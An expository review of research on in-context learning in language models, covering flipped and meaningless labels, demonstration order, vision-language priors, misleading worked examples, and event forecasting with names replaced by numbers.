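Krishna Kumar's results with more than two classes are better evidence of failure to learn flipped labels. For the news articles in AG News, the flip replaced each label with the next one in the cycle world, sports, business, technology. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the true label for 43.9% of the articles, the flipped label for 20.8% and one of the other two labels for the remaining 35%. The demonstrations therefore disrupted its usual answers without teaching it the new rule. However, the model had to learn four replacements instead of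 a single swap, and eight demonstrations provide an average of only two examples per topic.

Flipped labels even improved accuracy in one task. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised duplicate questions with 40.6% accuracy without demonstrations, 78.4% with eight correct ones and 71.6% with eight flipped ones. The flipped demonstrations must have conveyed something useful besides their labels, such as what the task is or how to answer, which fits task recognition. Flipped-label scores also need to be compared with scores for correct labels, because a low score alone doesn't show that a model followed the flipped labels. On a paraphrase task, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.8% with flipped labels, but it scored only 42.9% with correct ones.

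Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found the opposite in models even smaller than most of these. They tested seven base models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Three were transformers, the usual design, which can access every earlier token directly. Two were state-space models (Mamba and Mamba2), which compress all earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size, and two combined both designs. On 16 classification datasets, the researchers consistently replaced each correct label with a wrong one and scored the models' answers against the new labels. All seven models did better with these demonstrations than with none, and the transformers improved most as the number of demonstrations rose to 32.

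This shows that flipping does not depend on the transformer design, but a model can improve on its score without demonstrations and still mostly follow its prior. If the baseline is also scored against the flipped labels, a model that follows its prior starts far below chance, and a rise from 20% to 45% would count as a gain of 25 points even though the prior still decides most answers. The results for Mamba2 and Zamba2, one of the mixed designs, fit this explanation. Both gained almost nothing from correct labels, where their prior already helped them, but did gain from flipped ones. Models of this size clearly respond to contradictory labels, but Krishna Kumar's figures suggest that with eight demonstrations they usually do not follow those labels.

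### More demonstrations

If small models need more evidence before they give up a prior, longer prompts should help. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) with prompts that ran to hundreds of demonstrations or more. In later papers, Liu cites the result as evidence that many demonstrations can overcome a model's biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override the meaning of labels even with hundreds of examples. Both can be true if the number of demonstrations needed depends on the model.

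Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reused the flipped-label test from that work, in which the model reads sentences of financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped among the classes. In their main experiments, which concerned a different kind of prior, they gave chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 128 examples of answers that suit an unusual persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the models were to answer the next question in the same way.

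The models' behaviour hardly changed with the first few examples, then changed quickly, and then levelled off near its maximum. Bayesian accounts predict this kind of S-shaped curve. The researchers chose personas that models learn relatively fast so that the whole curve would fit within 128 examples. If learning flipped labels follows the same kind of curve, a study that stops at eight or 16 demonstrations may end before the steep part, and researchers may mistake a slow start for an inability to learn.

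The task matters as well as the number of examples. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, it had to answer "No" when they did and "Yes" when they did not. Prompting alone performed poorly on this version, and fine-tuning did significantly better. The model has to work out the path and then reverse its conclusion, which is harder than reversing a simple judgement about a film review.

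### The order of the demonstrations

If a model weighed all its evidence equally, its predictions would not depend on where in the prompt the flipped labels appear. Kossen and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations. The normal ones came first in one version, the flipped ones came first in another, and the two alternated in a third. They ran the test only where models had already learned flipped labels well, and repeated each condition 500 times.

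When the labelling rule changed partway through the prompt, models' predictions began to change immediately. After equal numbers of demonstrations of each rule, models favoured the more recent one in almost all combinations of model and task. Part of the apparent difficulty of overriding prior knowledge may therefore come from models giving less weight to flipped demonstrations near the beginning of a long prompt than to those at the end. Two prompts with the same share of flipped labels can also give different results, depending on the order of the demonstrations.

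Liu found that position had a much stronger effect in prompts where all eight demonstrations had the same label, the opposite of the right answer. Replacing the last demonstration, just before the query, with a correct one raised accuracy from zero to 100%, but replacing the first had no effect. Liu also tested one model, Pythia with 1 billion weights, with 16 demonstrations that all had the wrong label, and its accuracy was still zero.

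Liu calls this failure "fixation" and argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. To test this, Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five short strings, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", which carried no information about the inputs. In four models, these strings together received 42 to 67% of the probability, while the correct answer, "dog", received less than 0.2%. In another experiment, the possible answers were dog, cat, bird and fish. Giving all eight demonstrations the same wrong label reduced three models' accuracy from 78–92% to zero. When the labels varied but did not include "dog", its probability fell by a factor of 1.6 to 9.4.

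Low accuracy alone does not prove task learning, because these prompts contain no rule that links inputs to labels. Flipped-label prompts that contain both labels rule out the explanation that the model only copies from the list of labels. Such a model would still have to choose between the two labels and would score about 50%, so a model that scores well below that must be using the pairing of inputs and labels to some extent.

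### Pictures that contradict expectations

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the prior was wrong and the demonstrations were right, the reverse of the experiments described so far. The models take images as well as text, and tend to answer from expectation when a picture is unusual. For example, a model often answers two when asked how many legs are visible on a peacock with three. The demonstrations were other pictures, such as one of a dog with five legs, paired with correct answers.

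The benchmark has five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, and judging the direction of an object or its position relative to another. Some pictures match expectations and others contradict them. The researchers balanced the labels in the demonstrations so that a model could not improve just by learning that certain answers are common. They compared results on the two kinds of picture because demonstrations that only taught the answer format should help with both.

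In the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy by 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectations and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. With 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on contradictory pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to contradictory pictures. At judging direction in contradictory pictures, the 8-billion model became 11.5 points worse, while the largest improved by 39.8 points. Shuffling the labels in the demonstrations hardly changed the small models' results, which suggests that they made little use of how pictures and labels were paired.

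The improvement appeared in more than one model family. Five models with roughly 30 billion weights (three from the Qwen series, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-4) gained 9.7 to 30.3 points on ordinary and contradictory pictures combined. The table shows the gain in percentage points on contradictory pictures for Qwen3-VL models of different sizes.

| Task | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 235 billion |
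|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +11.0 | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 |
| Colour | +0.3 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | +2.3 | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 |
| Direction | +8.5 | -11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 |
| Position | +1.2 | -3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 |

As with flipped labels, larger models depart from their priors more readily, but they may use the demonstrations differently. Following flipped labels requires a mapping that the model would never use otherwise. To count a peacock's legs, the model only needs the demonstrations to indicate that the question is about the picture rather than peacocks in general. It can then use an ability it already has, so this is closer to task recognition than to learning a new rule.

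In another experiment that supports that interpretation, Wang and colleagues asked models to count between eight and 16 simple shapes. Such models do this task poorly, even though it sets up no misleading expectation. Demonstrations did not consistently improve accuracy, and for some numbers they lowered it. The examples could direct a model to an ability it already had, but they did not make a weak ability reliable.

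### What large models do now

Large models of 2026 often follow demonstrations that contradict established facts. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 3,500 questions from seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt presents a false theory and several worked examples that apply it consistently, then ends with a question whose correct answer, based on standard textbook principles, differs from the theory's. The wording hints that the theory is, for example, someone's personal idea, but no prompt includes a statement that it is false or an instruction to ignore it.

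The table gives the share of answers, in per cent, that matched reality, the false theory or neither.

| Model | Reality | False theory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6 | 40.4 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3 | 49.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2 | 53.2 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4 | 56.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9 | 81.9 | 5.2 |

All six models can evidently adopt a rule that conflicts with what they know, and five did so more often than they gave the real answer. The ranking does not measure how well each model can learn such a rule, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have worked out the false theory as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash but given more weight to the hints in the wording. Li and colleagues count the real answer as correct, but a user who supplies several consistent examples could reasonably expect the model to continue the pattern.

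The theory's description might have misled the models even without the examples, so Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models after removing the examples, the description, or both. Among answers that matched either reality or the theory, they measured the share that matched reality. This share rose by an average of 29.8 percentage points without the examples, 7.5 without the description, and 43.8 without both, so most of the effect came from the examples.

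Model size made less difference here than in the flipped-label experiments. From the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to the one with 14 billion, the share of real answers fell only from 27.6% to 24.1%, while the score on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The smallest model may not know many of the facts, and so may have no prior knowledge to override when it follows the examples.

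## Experiments with meaningless labels

Unlike flipped labels, labels with no connection to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", do not contradict what a model already knows. Large models classify text with such labels almost as accurately as with ordinary ones, while small models usually lose more accuracy. This is good evidence that models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but weaker evidence that they learn new tasks, because they can still infer the task from the inputs.

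### Removing the prior without opposing it

In the simplest picture, the meaning of the label words and the pattern in the demonstrations have separate effects that add up. The model's preference for the label that the demonstrations call for is then

```
ordinary labels:       demonstrations + word meaning
flipped labels:        demonstrations - word meaning
meaningless labels:    demonstrations
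```

As this picture implies, Lu and colleagues found that models almost always did better with meaningless labels than with flipped ones. The difference was largest in medium-sized models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 classified 94% of film-review snippets correctly when the labels were "foo" and "bar". When the labels were flipped and its answers were marked against the flipped labels, it scored 74 percentage points lower.

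### Model size and the difficulty of the task

Lu and colleagues used the six two-class datasets from their flipped-label test and added TREC, which sorts questions into six types and so needed six labels (Foo, Bar, Iff, Roc, Ket and Dal). Each prompt again had 16 demonstrations per class. In three model families (PaLM, OpenAI's instruction-trained models and its code-trained Codex models), larger models lost less accuracy than small ones when meaningless labels replaced ordinary ones. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations. The researchers concluded that small models rely mainly on what the label words mean.

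In a version of the test with eight demonstrations per class, accuracy rose abruptly with model size on two datasets: RTE, the entailment task, and ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset. Two of the three Codex models were close to guessing on both, but the third, code-davinci-002, scored above 80%. PaLM improved on ETHOS between 8 and 62 billion weights, but on RTE only at 540 billion.

These jumps may not mark the size at which a model becomes able to learn a mapping. RTE is hard for weaker models with any labels, and the largest GPT-3 model scores no better than chance on it even when the labels are ordinary words. A model that cannot judge entailment cannot learn which symbol stands for which judgement. On easier datasets, including film reviews and TREC, even small models beat chance with few demonstrations. The smallest of the instruction-trained OpenAI models, text-ada-001, reached 80% on film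 reviews with 16 demonstrations per class.

### Other labels and other wording

The choice of "foo" and "bar" as labels made little difference to accuracy, at least for code-davinci-002. Lu and colleagues also tested the model with digits, letters and the names of fruit as labels, and reversed each assignment, so that "0" stood for negative reviews in one version and positive ones in another. Accuracy stayed about the same in most cases, and ordinary labels had no consistent advantage. On two other tasks, answering questions and working out what a pronoun refers to, the model did little better than chance whatever the labels, so the researchers left those tasks out of their other experiments.

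Lu and colleagues also tried six neutral layouts, including an arrow between input and label and the headings "Student" and "Teacher". Average accuracy for code-davinci-002 ranged from 77.9% to 87.7%, depending on the layout. Headings that name the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", lowered the accuracy of the smallest Codex model on all three datasets tested but hardly affected the largest. They suggest that such words make a small model more likely to rely on its prior knowledge instead of the example pairs.

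### A new assignment for every prompt

Pan and colleagues ran a similar test with the same models and 16 datasets from their random-label experiment. The datasets covered sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. For their main results, the researchers used digits as labels and reassigned the digits to classes for every test item. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations.

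Small models scored about the same however many demonstrations they had, but larger models' accuracy rose steeply with both size and the number of demonstrations. Meaningless labels mostly gave lower accuracy than random labels drawn from the ordinary words when models were small or had eight demonstrations, but clearly higher accuracy when the largest models had 32.

Pan and colleagues interpret this crossover as task learning overtaking task recognition, but part of the crossover may occur because large models rely more on the example pairs, so random labels mislead them.

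As the GPT-3 models grew larger, their accuracy with digits as labels rose less on entailment and paraphrase tasks than on sentiment tasks. Digits and letters also worked somewhat better than characters such as "@" and "#". Pan and colleagues suspected that this was because digits and letters are more common in pre-training text. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the Pythia models followed patterns built from random tokens less well when the tokens were rare.

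### Conflicting results for GPT-3

The two studies found conflicting results for davinci, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights. Lu and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy with meaningless labels than the smaller GPT-3 models did, and they could not explain why. Pan and colleagues found that, given only 16 demonstrations, davinci did as well when the labels were digits as when they were gold labels. The table compares how the two studies tested the model.

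| | Lu and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 7 | 16 |
| Meaningless labels | "Foo" and "Bar", fixed assignment | Digits, new assignment for each test item |
| Wording with ordinary labels | Neutral ("Input", "Output") | Names the task |
| Wording with meaningless labels | Neutral ("Input", "Output") | Neutral or none |
| Demonstrations | 16 per class | 8, 16 or 32 in total |
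| Test items per dataset | 100 | 150 |

The number of demonstrations cannot explain the disagreement, because Lu and colleagues used at least 32 per prompt, which should have made the mapping easier to learn. The wording of the prompts probably doesn't explain it either. Pan and colleagues included phrases like "Is this hate speech?" with gold labels but not with digits. If those phrases help, they should have widened the gap between the two conditions, but the gap disappeared.

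The choice of datasets may better explain the difference. With ordinary labels, davinci was already at chance on two of the seven datasets that Lu and colleagues used, so its losses with meaningless labels must come from the other five. Pan and colleagues averaged results over 16 datasets, several of them difficult. If davinci did poorly on many of these with gold labels, matching its gold-label average was not very hard. Losses on some datasets could also have been offset by gains on others.

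The labels themselves may also matter. Lu and colleagues found that different kinds of label work equally well, but they showed this only for code-davinci-002, a much stronger model than davinci. Davinci may handle "0" and "1" but not "Foo" and "Bar". Neither study tested davinci with both kinds of label on the same datasets, so the cause is still unknown.

### Small models of 2025

Newer models show the same trend with size. Gao and Gao tested four Qwen3 base models on easy distinctions, such as animals versus food, English versus Spanish, and good versus bad experiences, with six demonstrations per class. The table shows the average margin, in nats, by which each model preferred the label consistent with the demonstrations.

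| Labels | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "foo" and "bar" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| "zorp" and "quil" | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.57 | 1.88 |
| Words that name the classes | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| The same words, flipped | -0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest model's margin corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1 and the largest model's to about 11 to 1. All four models did better with meaningless labels than with flipped ones, as Lu and colleagues found in older models.

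By this measure, however, larger models lose more when labels are no longer meaningful, with the loss rising from 1.9 nats in the smallest model to 4.3 in the largest. Lu and colleagues found the opposite because they measured accuracy. A large model can lose most of its margin and still give the right answer, whereas a small one has only a small margin to lose. Small models' greater loss of accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the meaning of labels influences large models less.

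These margins also do not quite fit the simple addition at the start of this section. If they did, the contribution of word meaning would cancel out when the margins for ordinary and flipped labels are averaged, and the average would equal the margin for meaningless labels. The average is 1.07 nats in the smallest model and 3.90 in the largest, well above the margins for "foo" and "bar". Demonstrations apparently have more influence when the labels are familiar words. In models with three to four billion weights, Gao and Gao traced part of the difference to components that help copy familiar words to the output but have little effect for arbitrary tokens. A test with meaningless labels can therefore underestimate how much a model uses the pairing of inputs with labels in an ordinary prompt.

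### Accepting a symbol as an answer

A model has to treat "foo" and "bar" as possible answers before it can choose correctly between them, but it can do this even when the examples contain no rule to learn. When Liu labeled all eight demonstrations "foo", four small models put more than 92% of their probability on "foo" for the next item. High probability on the labels therefore does not show that a model has learned the task.

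A model can also fail at this first step. Gao and Gao wrote prompts with four demonstrations, each with a different label. Qwen3-4B answered with one of those labels in only 10% of the prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B in 67%. The lack of repeated labels may also explain a result from Lu and colleagues. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, scored close to zero on most datasets with one demonstration per class, but not with two or more. Choosing at random between "foo" and "bar" would have given about 50%, so the model was probably answering with other words. A very low score with few demonstrations may therefore mean that the model isn't using the labels as answers, even if it could have learned the mapping.

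Yang and colleagues found that the two steps depend on partly separate components in Llama 3 and other models. The components that favour the correct label over the others still mattered when the labels were arbitrary tokens.

### What the inputs give away

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the reviews remain readable, so a model that can already tell positive reviews from negative ones only needs to learn which symbol stands for which class.

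How well could such a model do? Suppose it sorts a share a of two-class texts correctly and chooses the assignment that fits most of the demonstrations. If m is the probability that it chooses the right assignment, then

```
accuracy  =  m × a  +  (1 - m) × (1 - a)
```

If a model sorts 90% of texts correctly and has to learn only which label goes with which class, it scores 82% after one demonstration, 88% after three and 89% after five. If it sorts only 60% correctly, it scores 52% after one demonstration and 56% after 15, because its sorting errors make it harder both to learn the label assignment and to answer the query. The weaker results on entailment that Pan and colleagues reported are therefore to be expected even from a model that learns only the assignment.

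On easy two-class tasks, this hypothetical model can improve very little after five demonstrations. A real model that keeps improving up to 32 demonstrations may be learning something more, such as where a dataset separates mild praise from neutrality, or it may just be slow to work out which label goes with which class. On TREC, the demonstrations must provide more information because six labels can be assigned to six classes in 720 ways, but a model may still know the question types from pre-training.

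One experiment by Lu and colleagues helps show which models sort by sentiment. They took demonstrations from one collection of film reviews and queries from another, and used "foo" and "bar" as labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four instruction-trained OpenAI models, in presumed order of size.

| Demonstrations and queries | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
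|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2, then Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, then SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

Changing the collection should hardly affect a model that sorts reviews by tone and then matches symbols to the groups. The two larger models behaved this way, but the smaller ones lost 26 to 36 points, probably because they had relied on features specific to one collection, such as its wording or the length of its snippets. The larger models may therefore have relied more on prior knowledge of sentiment to succeed with meaningless labels than the smaller ones did.

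Lu and colleagues also found that when they scrambled the words of the inputs, even their largest models did no better than guessing on almost every dataset, which confirms that meaningless labels are learnable mainly when the inputs make sense. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) uses arbitrary labels to train models to rely more on the examples, but changing the labels alone doesn't make a familiar task new to the model.

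A stronger test needs inputs that are readable but do not suggest the rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) adapts such a test from an experiment with people. The model reads descriptions of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out from labelled examples which objects a made-up adjective describes. The rule might be "same shape as a yellow object", which nobody could guess from the descriptions alone. Niu and colleagues went further and built both inputs and labels from random tokens. In one task, the label depends on which token appears in a short list, so knowing what the words mean does not help the model find the rule. For example, "40 ids node" and "ids Tim yes" are both labelled "gluten" because they contain "ids".

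## Replacing names with numbers in event forecasting

In most experiments with meaningless labels, the inputs stay readable, so a model can still use prior knowledge about them. Lee and colleagues removed much of that knowledge by giving models lists of dated events in which numbers replaced every name. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, forecast events about as well from numbers as from names. This is good evidence that a model can use patterns in a prompt without knowledge of what the events are about. However, many of the right answers only repeat earlier events, and later studies found that names matter a lot in some other tasks.

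### The forecasting task

A temporal knowledge graph is a set of dated facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a time. In this format, Los Angeles winning the 2022 Super Bowl becomes (Super Bowl, champion, Los Angeles, 2022). A forecasting query leaves out the object or the subject of a later fact:

```
(subject, relation, ?, time)        e.g. (Super Bowl, champion, ?, 2023)
(?, relation, object, time)
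```

The model has to fill the gap using facts with earlier dates. A graph can contain hundreds of thousands of facts, far more than fit in a prompt, so Lee and colleagues selected a history for each query. An "entity" history contains past facts about the same subject, whatever the relation. A "pair" history contains only past facts with the same subject and the same relation, which for the Super Bowl query means a list of past champions. In the main experiments, the selected facts had to have the known entity in the same position, subject or object, as in the query. Adding facts with it in the other position usually lowered accuracy slightly.

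These prompts have no separate demonstrations, but each past fact works much like one. The subject, relation and time correspond to the input, and the object to the label. Unlike film reviews, the inputs in a pair history differ only in their dates, so the model has to find a pattern over time instead of a rule that links different inputs to different labels.

### The same facts in two forms

For the Super Bowl query, a shortened lexical prompt looks like this:

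```
2000: [Superbowl, Champion, 0. St Louis]
2001: [Superbowl, Champion, 1. Baltimore]
2002: [Superbowl, Champion, 2. New England]
...
2023: [Superbowl, Champion,
```

If the Super Bowl is entity 0, the three teams are entities 1 to 3, and "Champion" is relation 0, the index prompt for the same facts is:

```
2000: [0, 0, 0. 1]
2001: [0, 0, 1. 2]
2002: [0, 0, 2. 3]
...
2023: [0, 0,
```

In both versions, the number before the full stop is an answer label, and each team keeps the same label whenever it appears. Lee and colleagues added these labels because names differ in how many tokens they contain, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. With the labels, the model only has to predict a number. They took the 100 most probable next tokens, kept only the numbers and ranked them by probability. If "2" ranked first, the forecast was New England. If the correct label was not among the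 100 tokens, they counted the answer as wrong.

This method works poorly for models that split numbers into single digits, such as the original LLaMA, because a label like "12" becomes more than one token. Lee and colleagues found that such models did worse than others of the same size.

They also tried the Super Bowl question with names and no labels. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, predicted Kansas City, the actual winner. The model came out in 2022, before the game, so the result could not have been in its training data. GPT-J predicted Los Angeles, the previous champion. The small OpenAI model text-ada-001 answered "Carolina", a team that has never won the Super Bowl, so the model must have taken the name from its prior knowledge and not from the list of champions. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo replied that it could not predict the future.

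### Forecasts without training on the graph

Lee and colleagues used five datasets. YAGO and WIKI contain facts that often last for years, such as which club an athlete plays for. ICEWS14 and ICEWS18 contain daily political events, such as a politician visiting a country or consulting another politician. The researchers built the fifth, ACLED-CD22, from records of battles and attacks on civilians in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique.

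They compared GPT-NeoX with five methods designed for this kind of forecasting, most of them neural networks. Those methods learn from the earlier part of each graph, which in WIKI contains 539,286 facts. GPT-NeoX was not trained on the graphs and saw at most 100 past facts per query. The table gives Hits@1, the share of queries for which the top-ranked answer is correct.

| Dataset | Test facts | Trained methods, lowest to highest | GPT-NeoX, entity history | GPT-NeoX, pair history |
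|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 20,026 | 0.590–0.845 | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| WIKI | 63,110 | 0.483–0.786 | 0.694 | 0.721 |
| ICEWS14 | 7,371 | 0.272–0.332 | 0.324 | 0.297 |
| ICEWS18 | 49,995 | 0.191–0.223 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| ACLED-CD22 | 222 | 0.009–0.446 | 0.324 | 0.317 |

GPT-NeoX always scored within the range of the trained methods, though never the highest, and on ICEWS14 it came within 0.008 of the top score. These results used index prompts, which replace names with numbers.

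For these results, the researchers added the true facts to the history after each date. In a harder version, the model had to build on its own forecasts, so errors could accumulate. GPT-NeoX's score on ICEWS14 fell to 0.247 in this version, below all four trained methods tested, which scored between 0.265 and 0.278.

### What happened when the names were removed

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of prompt using GPT-J. The next table gives its Hits@1 on each dataset.

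| Dataset | Entity history: names | Entity history: numbers | Pair history: names | Pair history: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| WIKI | 0.607 | 0.610 | 0.645 | 0.646 |
| ICEWS14 | 0.285 | 0.293 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.149 | 0.160 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| ACLED-CD22 | 0.293 | 0.364 | 0.277 | 0.331 |

They reported an average difference of about 0.004 and concluded that prior knowledge of the names is unnecessary for this level of performance. On the four larger datasets, numbers did slightly better than names in 14 of 16 comparisons across all ways of selecting the history. But when GPT-J built on its own forecasts, names did slightly better in 12 of 16. Since neither format was consistently better, the small differences probably don't reflect a real benefit of either.

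The gap was much larger on ACLED-CD22, where numbers scored 0.071 higher than names with an entity history. But this dataset has only 222 test facts, and names scored 0.007 higher when the history also included facts with the known entity in the other position. The dataset is more useful as a check on memory, because its test events took place between October 2021 and March 2022, after GPT-J's release, so the model could not have read about them. GPT-J may well have read about some of the 2014 events in ICEWS14, yet real names did not help it there either.

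Lee and colleagues present their result as consistent with *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, in which Wei, Lu and colleagues found that large models can learn from examples without relying on meaning. But the study also found that small models depend heavily on the meaning of labels, and GPT-J is small by its standards. The forecasting result therefore does not follow from the study's claim about size. The difference may arise because choosing an item from a list already in the prompt is easier than learning which arbitrary label stands for which class.

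### How far repetition goes

The method can only produce answers that already appear in the history, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A model could therefore do fairly well by tracking what happened before, without finding any deeper pattern.

*History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) found that 92.7% of test facts in YAGO, 87.0% in WIKI, 52.4% in ICEWS14 and 50.4% in ICEWS18 had the same subject, relation and object as an earlier fact. With a pair history, these percentages are roughly the highest scores a model could achieve. GPT-NeoX scored 0.297 on ICEWS14, so it ranked the right answer first in about 57% of the cases where that was possible.

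There are two obvious ways to predict a repeat. One can choose the most recent answer or the most frequent one, and the better choice depends on the relation. A footballer will probably play for the same club as last year, so recency works well. For the winner of the German football league in 2010, recency points to Wolfsburg, the 2009 champion, while frequency points to Bayern Munich, which had won five of the previous nine titles. Gastinger and colleagues combined the two by giving each past occurrence at time k a weight that shrinks with its distance from the query time t:

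```
weight  =  2^( λ × (k - t) )
```

If λ is zero, every occurrence counts equally and the rule ranks answers by frequency. If λ is 1 or more, each occurrence outweighs all earlier ones combined, so the rule always picks the most recent answer. The researchers chose λ separately for each relation. For facts that had never occurred before, they added a second score based on how often an object appears with that relation for any subject. Compared with 11 published methods, this simple method ranked first on two of five datasets and third on another.

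Lee and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX with plain versions of the frequency and recency rules. The table gives Hits@1 scores, and for GPT-NeoX it shows the better score from the two histories.

| Dataset | Most frequent | Most recent | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 0.766 | 0.886 | 0.787 |
| WIKI | 0.549 | 0.701 | 0.721 |
| ICEWS14 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.324 |
| ICEWS18 | 0.141 | 0.120 | 0.196 |

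On YAGO, copying the most recent answer worked much better than GPT-NeoX and also beat every trained method. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how YAGO and WIKI represent time. A player's eight years at a club appear as eight separate facts, one for each year, so last year's answer is usually still right. High scores on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence that a model can find complex patterns.

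The political events are a better test, and GPT-NeoX clearly beat both rules on them. Its advantage was mostly in ranking the right answer first. On ICEWS18, the right answer was among its top ten for 41.4% of queries, only slightly more than the frequency rule's 40.9%.

A model could beat both of these rules just by combining frequency with recency, so the method from Gastinger and colleagues is a harder test. They report mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query a score of 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Lee and colleagues do not report this measure, but their figures for ICEWS14 give a lower limit. GPT-NeoX ranked the right answer first for 32.4% of queries, second or third for 13.6%, and fourth to tenth for 10.5%. Its mean reciprocal rank must therefore be at least

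```
0.324 × 1  +  0.136 × 1/3  +  0.105 × 1/10  =  0.380
```

The combined rule scored 0.372. Small differences in how the two groups processed the data could explain a gap of this size, but GPT-NeoX's 0.380 is a lower bound, and its true score is probably higher. So on ICEWS14, the model seems to have used something in the history beyond a well-tuned mixture of frequency and recency.

When Lee and colleagues also removed the dates from the prompts, accuracy fell, and it tended to fall further when they shuffled the facts as well. The model must therefore use the order of events. But shuffling would also lower the accuracy of a forecaster that simply gives more weight to recent facts, so this result does not show that the model finds complex sequences.

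### Where a benefit of names could hide

Even with names in the prompt, the model had to answer with a number. Any information the model had learned about New England's current players could help only by raising the probability of the token "2". This might be harder for a model than predicting the words "New England", in which case the comparison would underestimate the value of names. Having the model answer with the name in one version and the entity number in the other would test this, but Lee and colleagues did not report such a test.

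The lexical prompts also left out real dates, which a model would need to recall an event. In the example from Mozambique, the names are real, but the dates appear as day 568, day 569 and so on. A model that had read about an attack in a particular village in March 2022 would have trouble recognising day 571 as the date of that attack. The test therefore measures the value of names without real dates, which may be lower than the value of both together.

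Similar average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. Names could help the model answer a query about a well-known politician but mislead it on a query about a minor official with the same surname. If names helped and misled equally often, replacing them with numbers would leave Hits@1 unchanged even though the model had relied on them. Lee and colleagues compare overall scores, so it is unclear how often the two prompts led to the same answer.

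Replacing names with numbers only stops the model from using what it knows about the entities and relations. GPT-J had almost certainly seen many lists and tables in pre-training, and may have learned from them that recent or frequent entries are likely to return. It could still use this general knowledge with the numbered prompts. So the model may recognise a familiar kind of task, continuing a dated list, while taking the particular answer from the prompt.

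### An exception that depends on the history

Names did help gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It scored 0.1858 on ICEWS14 with names and 0.1615 with numbers. Lee and colleagues suggest that models trained this way make better use of prior knowledge. However, both scores are far below GPT-J's 0.28 to 0.29 on the same dataset, and below the 0.243 from always choosing the most frequent answer. The researchers also had to instruct the model to reply with a single number and no explanation. Because gpt-3.5-turbo used the history poorly with both names and numbers, its small gain from names may not apply to a model that uses the history well.

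Liao, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *GenTKG*, found that the advantage of names disappeared when they chose the past facts more carefully. They first searched the training data for pairs of relations where one tends to follow the other. For example, Angela Merkel spoke with Barack Obama by telephone in July 2014 and consulted him in August. If many such pairs occur, a telephone discussion becomes evidence for a later consultation between the same two people. For each query, they then picked up to 50 past facts whose relations best predicted the relation in question.

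The table gives Hits@1 for gpt-3.5-turbo on ICEWS14, using a version of the model from February 2024.

| How the researchers chose the history | Names | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Recent facts, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Facts selected by learned rules | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Liao and colleagues infer that the model relies more on patterns over time than on the meaning of names. The way events were selected may explain part of the result. In an ordinary history, a model given the words "make an appeal or request" can use them to pick out the relevant earlier events, whereas a model given only relation numbers cannot. The learned rules select relevant events in advance, so the words add less. This would explain why names lost their advantage, but not why numbers did better by 0.05.

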